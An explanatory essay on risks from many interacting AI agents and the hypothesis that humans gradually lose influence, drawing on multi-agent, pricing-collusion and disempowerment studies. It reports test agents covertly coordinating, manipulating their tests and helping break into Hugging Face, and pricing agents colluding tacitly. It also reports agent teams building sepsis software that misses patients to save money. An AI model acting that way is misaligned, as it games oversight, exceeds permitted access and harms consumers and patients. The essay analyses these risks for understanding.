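Police officers mostly type plate numbers into Flock's search page themselves, and many landlords still read a credit report before they choose a tenant. Institutions have begun to hand such steps to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, act with tools such as email or a database, check the result and repeat. An agent can do what its owner wants and still help produce an outcome that no owner wants, because the outcome also depends on other institutions' agents.

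Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. In mid-2026 these organisations mostly used agents for office work that staff could check, or gave them narrow jobs with customers. Few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. But agents can affect each other without a planned connection. The insurer Allianz has an agent that settles simple claims, and major retailers run pricing systems that respond to competitors' prices many times a day.

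### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among agents by the agents' goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to reach it. Suppose a city runs one agent for rent subsidies and another for public housing, and both have the goal of getting Joan Petrie into a flat. The subsidy agent approves only people who have an address, and the housing agent offers flats only to people who have an approved subsidy. Joan has neither, so each agent waits for the other and she doesn't get a flat.

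Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. In one of their simulations, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to let an ambulance pass. One had been trained to pull over to the right, as is the convention in America, and the other to the left. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 attempts, while copies without this training did so in two. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, but each copy followed its own convention correctly.

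In this classification, conflict means that agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The two lenders who both monitor their customers are an example. AI agents could create new conflicts by making it easy to act selfishly. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later.

The same could happen with housing. Suppose 100 people want 100 similar flats and each applies for five, so each landlord reads about five applications. An agent can apply for all 100 in minutes, and nobody wants to apply for fewer than everyone else. Every landlord then gets 100 applications and has an agent discard those with low credit scores. There are still only 100 flats, but now no landlord reads Joan's explanation of her low score.

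Agents collude when they cooperate where we don't want them to, as when two sellers keep their prices high. They can do this without anyone intending it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a case outside markets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked. All of these agents belonged to one company, so the case is better evidence that agents can organise themselves than that agents of rival institutions will collude.

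### How one error becomes three confirmations

Agents can also do harm by passing on one another's mistakes, whatever their goals. Hammond and colleagues call this error propagation and say it can lead to failures of any type.

Suppose one customer in 100 is dishonest, and Joan's insurer, her bank and an employer each use an agent to look for fraud. Each agent, using only its own evidence, would flag 90 percent of dishonest people and 5 percent of honest ones.

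1. Somebody hits Joan's parked car and she makes a claim. Her policy has her old address and the repair bill has her new one, so the insurer's agent flags the claim as possible fraud in a database that it shares with banks.
2. The bank's agent checks the database overnight, finds the flag, restricts her account and records the restriction.
3. Joan applies for a job handling cash. With her consent, the employer's hiring agent runs a background check, finds both entries and marks her as high risk.
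4. The insurer's agent returns to the claim and looks for more evidence. It finds that a bank and an employer have also flagged her, and changes "possible fraud" to "almost certain fraud".

Of 10,000 people, 100 are dishonest. An agent would flag 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 honest people, so someone with one flag has a 90 in 585 chance of being dishonest, or about 15 percent. If all three agents had examined the same 10,000 people independently, they would all have flagged about 73 dishonest people and one honest one, so someone with three flags would have a 98 percent chance of being dishonest. The insurer's agent treats Joan's chance as 98 percent, but it is still about 15 percent because the bank's agent and the hiring agent added no evidence of their own.

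Each agent did what its owner would want, since a bank has more to lose by ignoring a correct warning than by acting on a wrong one. Human staff make this mistake too, but a clerk who thought the case odd might have phoned the insurer. More capable agents wouldn't necessarily help, since they can copy a wrong flag just as accurately.

Reid and colleagues point out that when an error crosses from one organisation to another, neither can see its whole path. One technique they describe is to tag each piece of data with its origin, which would let the insurer's agent see that both new entries came from its own entry. Even when agents copy nothing from each other, their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it seems. Törnberg notes that they may share underlying models, and therefore errors, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture.

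The flags could also be hard to remove. Suppose each agent flags anyone whom at least one other institution has flagged. Joan sends the insurer proof that she moved, and it clears her. That night its agent finds the other two institutions' flags and flags her again. To clear her name for good, she needs all three institutions to remove their flags before any of their agents checks again.

### Processes that outlast any one participant

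In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) calls processes like this one robust agent-agnostic processes. They tend to continue when somebody interferes with one participant, and it matters little which participant carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People can swap places at the front without changing where the group ends up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it.

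Critch applied the idea to competition between companies that use AI. In his story of a "production web", companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for banks and regulators run by people to follow. They make people rich for a while, but eventually use up the land, water and air that people need to live. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, while countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries with lax ones. All three versions have the same outcome because competition keeps removing whoever is slowest.

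The argument assumes that institutions become faster and cheaper to run as they hand more decisions to AI. This creates a race dynamic, in which delegation spreads no matter who starts it. As the decisions multiply, people can check a smaller share of them. Suppose a manager can review 50 decisions a day and would reject one in 100. If an agent makes 100 decisions a day, she sees half of them, and one she would have rejected goes through about every second day. If it makes 10,000, about 100 go through every day. Together, the institutions may then drift toward an outcome that none of their owners would have chosen.

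The weakest premise is that competition prevents institutions from keeping people in charge. Competition rewards companies that produce cheaply, but it doesn't determine what their owners do with the profits. Owners who were running short of food could spend those profits on farms. An agent that served them well would also warn them of the danger and help them negotiate with their rivals. A defender of the argument can reply that the owners will have told their agents to stop consulting them because it took too long, and that each owner would want the others to slow down first.

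Much therefore depends on how much money and time human supervision takes. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from each account, its agent flags one account in 100, and a person reviews each flag for $50. The reviews cost 50 cents per account, which is too little for a competitor to exploit. But if a human check delayed every loan by two days, and borrowers took the first offer they got, the bank could lose most of its borrowers. Critch's mechanism is more plausible in businesses where speed decides who wins. His stories illustrate how the process could work, but they are not evidence that it will end in extinction. That would require people to fail to intervene for a long time. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment relies on a similar mechanism.

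*TASRA*, by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), classifies large-scale harms from AI into six types by who is accountable for them. In one type, nobody in particular is mainly responsible, because many parties created or used the systems involved. In the other five, an AI system has a bigger effect than its makers expected, an AI system has a worse effect than they expected, a company knows about the harm and carries on, criminals use AI as a weapon, or states do.

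At first, no one is mainly responsible for the harm from Joan's three flags. But if the bank discovers that it has restricted 500 honest customers because of copied flags, and keeps its rule because the rule is cheap, it is knowingly accepting the harm, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Separate agents and shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each person has their own agent and all the agents depend on something they share. It compared these teams with a single agent acting for everybody in 77 scenarios, most of which were run 20 times for each arrangement. The scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a budget for AI computing, programmers trying to get their fixes into a shared program before a deadline, patients competing for appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups sharing a food order or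 a trip.

The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the highest possible value. The clinic row shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to give one up.

| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
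|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Programmers' deadline** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic** | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the food and travel setting, one person made a special request, such as to pay more than an even share so others could pay less. The single agent honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents in these teams could send each other messages. When the researchers removed messaging, results in the computing setting fell to 7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5. At the clinic, however, agents without messaging did at least as well with four of the five models tested, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about patients.

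The reasons for failure varied. Many agents with a share in the computing budget did nothing, especially in larger groups. With four users, 66 percent of Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but with 16 users only 10 percent did. With food and travel, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in only about half to two-thirds of cases did it arrive before the agent committed the group's money. In most runs, some agent also made a change that went against the request.

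Some simple changes helped. The researchers reran failed food and travel cases with a check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Of Opus 5's failed cases, 73 percent succeeded with the check, compared with 46 percent when rerun unchanged. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent, well above the single agent's rate. Separate agents therefore did not have to do worse than a single agent, and at least part of the clinic's problem was a lack of clear rules.

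A single agent could help or harm people like Joan. If it served her insurer, bank and employer, it could detect that her three flags had the same origin. But it would also hold all the information the three had about her, and if it misjudged her, none of them would be likely to disagree.

Agents that are too alike can also hinder one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which every agent saw the same record and the group could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when the researchers added the same number to all nine agents' instructions, and rose to 7.25 when each agent got a different number. The different numbers seem to have helped only by making the agents less alike.

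### When safety is nobody's job

None of Joan's institutions was responsible for checking their combined effect on her. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a similar gap in teams whose agents all worked toward the same goals. One agent acted as manager and divided a programming project among eight others. The researchers compared the result with what one agent built alone, using five of Anthropic's models and about 30 runs of each arrangement.

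In one project, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the software couldn't meet both goals. To stay within budget, it could treat no more than 14 people, and at least half of those with sepsis would die.

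Teams of agents leaned further toward saving money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In a second project, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So how a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, may be a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another task.

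Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix this if they did notice. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to about 4 when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three respects. This result is a correlation, and it relies on another AI model's reading of the agents' records. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

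Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the project. Separate institutions would find this hard to copy, because no bank would let an insurer's agent rewrite its records. Joan's bank, insurer and employer also have no common owner who could appoint such an agent, as a bank can for its own team.

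These experiments show that agents can do worse together than alone, but not how often this happens in business. The researchers designed the tasks so that someone had to go without. Their agents had no contracts, regulators or angry customers to restrain them, and a real clinic that kept failing urgent patients would probably change its procedures. But real institutions could also do worse than the agents did, because they use software from different suppliers, keep secrets from each other, and sometimes profit from misleading each other, whereas all the agents in the sepsis project had the same goals.

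### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Pricing is the area where researchers can best compare simulations with a real market. Software that reacts to a competitor's prices can go wrong in simple ways. Hammond and colleagues recount how two sellers' programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 percent above the first's. Each round of adjustments raised the price by roughly a quarter, so a $100 book would reach $24 million in about 50 rounds.

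That loop made nobody any money, but more capable software can learn to keep prices profitably high. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $10,000 a week if both charge a high price and $6,000 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $15,000 and the other earns $2,000. In any single week, each station does better by cutting. But if its rival responds to a cut by charging the low price for the next two weeks, the station that cuts earns $15,000 + $6,000 + $6,000 = $27,000 over three weeks, less than the $30,000 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Software that learns this from experience will keep the price high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high this way without an agreement.

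Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn by trial and error to collude on high prices. In their simulated market, each program saw only past prices and its own profits, and could not send messages. The programs typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit possible from perfect collusion. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market where little else changed, so it was doubtful that real sellers would see the same result.

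*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, 2024) removed part of that doubt. It tested agents built on GPT-4 that set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably changed how high the prices went. A shop owner who asked an agent to look after her long-term profits could therefore end up colluding without knowing it.

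The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software around 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, a study by Stephanie Assad and co-authors found that the software raised stations' margins over wholesale prices by 9 percent where they had competitors. In places with only two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted it. Margins didn't change if only one did, as one would expect if the software worked by softening competition and not by cutting costs or predicting demand. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, 28 percent is a little over 2 cents.

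Assad and co-authors had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. They also couldn't see how the software made its decisions. Two stations that bought the same product might have ended up with similar high prices because it recommended similar prices to both, even if neither copy had learned anything about the other. If each station's software learned separately, the owners may have broken no law, because they made no agreement and competition law mostly forbids agreements.

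## The argument that humans gradually lose influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human participation. This loss would not require an AI system that rebels or a group that plans a takeover. Drivers who pay 2 cents a litre too much because two pricing programs have stopped competing still have some influence. They can buy less petrol, and they can complain to a government that needs their votes and taxes.

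The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning helps most with goals that are easy to measure, and so widens the gap between those goals and the ones people actually have. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Better street lighting would prevent 100 burglaries and so cut reports by 80. A reporting form so tedious that a quarter of those victims give up would cut reports by 200 without preventing any burglaries. Software designed to reduce reported crime as much as possible would recommend the form.

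Christiano expected people to catch such mistakes for a while, until the systems became too complex for them to correct. Investors would still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was changing the world. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. He also feared that some AI systems would seek influence for themselves, but the later argument about institutions doesn't depend on this.

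### Six premises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out that later argument in six claims, which amount to the following premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems useful to them partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
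3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread between systems, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If the failures become serious enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

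The argument depends mostly on its second and third premises. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody pays her to work. None of them has to care about her. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of the economy's output for over a century. If AI did nearly everyone's work for less, she would need another source of income, or coffee sellers would no longer have a reason to serve her.

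States have similarly depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they needed educated workers to keep their economies competitive. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to become more responsive to the people they ruled.

Institutions would replace people because it made sense for each of them individually, often under pressure to keep up with competitors. Expectations could speed this up. If students expect software to take over translation, fewer will train as translators. Agencies that can't find translators will then buy the software sooner.

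Nobody has seen a large society that runs without human labour, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen to people in one. The closest partial evidence comes from states that need little money from their citizens.

### States that live on oil

A rentier state is a country whose government relies mainly on outside income, such as oil sales, rather than taxes from its own people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate how a government becomes more independent of its citizens when it needs them less.

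Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year, and its leader is considering cancelling an election. He expects that protests and strikes would halve the tax citizens pay for a year. If taxes provide $90 billion of the budget, cancelling the election would cost him $45 billion. If oil provides $90 billion and taxes only $10 billion, it would cost $5 billion, and he could use oil money to raise soldiers' pay. A leader willing to give up to $20 billion to stay in office would therefore cancel the election only in the country that relies on oil.

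Saudi Arabia and Qatar fit this pattern, since their citizens pay no income tax on wages and can't vote their rulers out. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that export a lot of oil tend to be less democratic. But the Gulf states were monarchies before anyone found oil there. In a 2011 study that followed individual countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals.

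Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. The government saves much of its oil income in a fund and continues to tax people heavily. Alaska went further by abolishing its state income tax in 1980, and it pays residents a yearly dividend from its own oil fund. Its elections remain competitive, although it belongs to a larger democracy that would almost certainly stop a governor from cancelling them. These cases suggest that institutions can survive after the state comes to need less money from its citizens.

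However, Norway still needs Norwegians to nurse patients, teach children and staff the army. A government that doesn't need people's taxes usually still needs their work. A strike by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah a few months later. A state that ran its oilfields, offices and army with AI would not depend on workers in this way.

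The evidence from oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than the third premise. A government that needs people less can ignore them with less risk, but whether it does depends on its institutions and history. No oil state has come close to the independence from human labour that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, so Norway's good record doesn't show that its democracy would survive full automation.

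### How surveillance could replace consent

A government that doesn't need its citizens' money still has reason to fear them, because they can protest or revolt. It also has to keep police and soldiers loyal, since they may refuse to act against their neighbours. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces let them pass. The regime fell soon afterwards, despite its dense network of informers.

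Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both of these checks. Automated weapons and surveillance systems would not refuse orders out of sympathy, and watching a population would take far fewer people. If one officer can keep track of 50 people, a country with 10 million adults would need 200,000 officers to watch them all, and any of those officers might leak information or change sides. If AI lets one officer oversee 50,000 people, the country would need only 200.

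Surveillance can also stop a protest before it starts. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person joins a protest once enough others have. Suppose a city has 100 people, one of whom will protest alone. Another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up protesting. But if the police have read everyone's messages and arrest the person who would have joined second, the first protester stands alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. That one arrest keeps 98 other people at home, and an onlooker would probably conclude that nearly everyone was content.

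Real police would have to know how many companions each person needs, which people may not know about themselves. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that revolutions often surprise even those who take part in them, but allows that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict them.

Much of the necessary data could come from systems that institutions built for other reasons. Banks monitor payments to avoid fines, phone apps sell locations, and towns rent cameras to catch car thieves. If a government used these records to prevent protests, the resulting control would be deliberate and no longer emergent, but the government would spend far less than if it had to build the whole system from nothing.

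### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. The table gives invented yearly figures per person, in thousands of dollars.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
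|---|---|---|---|
| **Total output** | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **People's income** | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| **Cost of food, housing and energy** | 40 | 60 | 150 |

In the middle column, people have twice their old income, and more left over after paying for necessities. But their share of output has fallen from 60 to 12 percent, so most of the economy produces things for somebody or something else. In the last column, they earn the same amount, but demand from data centres and automated factories has raised the price of land and energy so much that people can't afford to live.

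The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment also applies outside the economy. Citizens of a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services, while elections had less and less influence on the state's decisions. Their disempowerment would then be relative. It would become absolute if the state came to treat them as a nuisance and took away their basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

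Kulveit and colleagues would count people's loss of influence as an enormous loss of human potential, even if people stayed comfortable. Some readers may disagree, since most people already live well with almost no individual say in what the economy produces. But comfortable people without power depend on the arrangement continuing, and if land prices began to rise as in the last column, they might have no way to stop it.

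Losing influence is worse if people can't regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet this standard by itself. Similarly, a retired woman who lets a fund manager invest her savings keeps control as long as she can understand the results and dismiss him, but she has lost most of it if she can do neither.

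Andrew Critch, who described the "production web", nonetheless estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, in a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote. The figure is his personal judgement and is not calculated from the argument.

### Risks that accumulate until something breaks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way small changes could add up to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh argues that many lesser harms from AI could weaken society until a shock it would otherwise have survived destroys it. Most discussion of existential risks from AI, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, concerns a single decisive event, such as the creation of a superintelligent system that nobody can stop.

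Suppose a country can withstand shocks of up to size 10. False news makes people stop trusting official advice, companies connect critical equipment to insecure networks, and mass unemployment empties the treasury. If each of these lowers the limit by 2, the country can withstand only shocks of up to size 4. A power cut of size 5, which the country would once have survived, now causes a collapse. An investigator who looked only at the final event would blame the power cut.

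In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents, financial markets crash, and riots follow. Years of manipulation and surveillance have destroyed trust, so governments can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Surveillance contributes to this collapse when citizens resist it and governments respond by watching them even more closely, which weakens democratic institutions. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, surveillance matters because it makes resistance fail. Evidence for one account may therefore count against the other. An automated state that maintained basic services and public order while ignoring its citizens would fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but it would be a poor example of a society close to collapse.

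Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies. That connection explains why a crisis might reach everyone, but not why nobody would recover. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

### Counting who can decide

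Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure whether people are losing influence. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. It looks at decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would stop it being decisive.

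The model has three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten possible groups of three. The table shows what happens to these ten coalitions as AI systems replace people.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
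|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| **4** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing one of the five human members with an AI eliminates six of the ten three-person coalitions that could pass a decision without AI support, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, only one such coalition remains, so all three people must agree to pass anything without AI support. With three AI members, no all-human coalition is left, and the AI members can pass anything without a human vote.

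The count may understate the AI members' power if they run on the same model. Suppose the two AI members always vote alike, and the three people vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. The AI members lose only if all three people oppose them, so they win 87.5 percent of the time. Each person is on the winning side 62.5 percent of the time, compared with about 69 percent if all five members were people voting independently.

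Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose their say, including human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Replacing people on the committee with AI systems does both, but either can happen alone. If the committee keeps its five people and adds two AI members, it needs four votes for a majority. Only five of the 35 possible four-member majorities are then all human, although no person has lost a seat.

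The remaining route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people choose from. Suppose five people award a grant by majority vote, and software picks five finalists from 200 applicants. Every majority that could decide the award consists of people, but none can fund the other 195 applicants. Similarly, the landlord whose agent discards applicants with low credit scores still chooses his tenant, but he can't choose Joan Petrie. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle, because people don't know about options they never see.

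In the model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The committee with three AI members has not reached this point, because nine mixed coalitions can still win a vote. It would do so if a new rule gave those three members the final say on everything. A human dictator would also be a single minimal coalition, so the number of coalitions shows how concentrated power is, but whether people hold that power depends on who is in the coalitions.

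Boudreaux thinks such a state could be irreversible because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back. Even if they did, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from all the institutions that had come to depend on it could be very costly.

A committee of five people who approve whatever the software recommends would still have ten all-human coalitions. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. But a falling override rate is ambiguous. If a manager used to reject ten recommendations in 100 and now rejects one, the software may have improved or she may have stopped reading them. Her employer could find out by slipping in 20 clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches.

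RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. For now, the model of how humans gradually lose influence specifies what to measure but doesn't show how far any government or company has moved toward the end state.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Researchers have better data on how individuals use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

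The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of an elaborate conspiracy. In others, people asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its messages word for word, and immediately returned to ask for the next one.

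Such cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that someone had adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048 percent, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may not return to tell the assistant. Even a low rate can affect many people, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

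About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least one kind of moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

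Someone can depend heavily on AI without losing any influence over institutions. A man who lets Claude write every message to his girlfriend has given up something important, but his employer still needs his work and the state still needs his taxes. A translator who never uses AI may still lose her job and her bargaining power to it. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and call the loss predicted by Kulveit and colleagues more permanent, structural and pervasive.

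The two could be connected through what people know. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people who get good answers from AI make less effort to learn, and so add less to the knowledge that everyone shares. Suppose each of 100 engineers can solve a problem herself, which is worth $50 to her and $5 to each of the 99 others, who read her notes. She can instead get an answer from AI that is worth $60 to her but leaves no notes for the others. Each engineer is better off using AI, whatever the others do. But if they all use it, each ends up with $60 instead of the $545 (50 + 99 × 5) she would have had if they had all solved their problems themselves.

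In the MIT model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off because they learn too little. If the same happened inside a government department, officials might lose the skills needed to take a task back from AI. The conversation study doesn't measure this because it covers consumers, mostly one conversation at a time.

### Resistance and conflict

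Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh model only feedback that makes the danger worse. He argues that they ignore negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that reduces it, and so leave out much of what usually happens when technology threatens people. He is disputing the fifth and sixth premises, that failures spread between systems and eventually leave people powerless.

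English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union may cushion job losses with social security, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how quickly companies adopt AI.

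A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. But if enough people believe that AI is about to take away their influence, they may organise to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for cases where the mere expectation of a technological breakthrough causes an upheaval large enough to redirect the technology.

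There is recent evidence of negative feedback. In the Netherlands, an automated system for tracking welfare benefits led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021, as Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recounts. Many American cities have also ended their contracts with Flock, the licence-plate camera company, though some only changed suppliers.

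Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can reply that resistance works only while institutions need the people who resist. A strike can stop most of a company's output if people do 80 percent of the work, but it may have little effect if they do 5 percent. The screenwriters had leverage because studios couldn't yet replace them, and Dutch voters had it because politicians needed their votes. People's leverage is therefore greatest early on, when the harm is small and easy to dismiss.

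Differences between countries may not last either. Christiano expected that states which slowed AI down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other allows full automation and grows by 10 percent. After ten years the second is nearly twice as large. That would put pressure on the slower country, but many small countries have kept their independence beside much larger ones.

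Jedlička concedes that rulers may suppress a revolt, and that a failed revolt can strengthen them. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios might hold for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique makes a smooth, uniform decline seem much less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he expects.

### Whether ownership and votes are enough

People might keep their influence without working if they owned the companies that use AI, or if they could vote on what those companies do. This is an objection to the third premise, that people must lose influence when institutions no longer need their labour. Many retired people already live on investments, and elected governments listen to them.

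Ownership would protect people only if they owned enough. A household with $10,000 in shares that return 5 percent a year receives $500, which doesn't replace a wage. Even large owners could see their share of total wealth shrink. Suppose all investments return 20 percent a year, and a family spends half of its return while automated companies reinvest all of theirs. The family's wealth grows by 10 percent a year, and total wealth grows by nearly 20 percent. After eight years the family is more than twice as rich, but its share of the total has roughly halved. This is relative disempowerment, and the family could avoid it by spending less.

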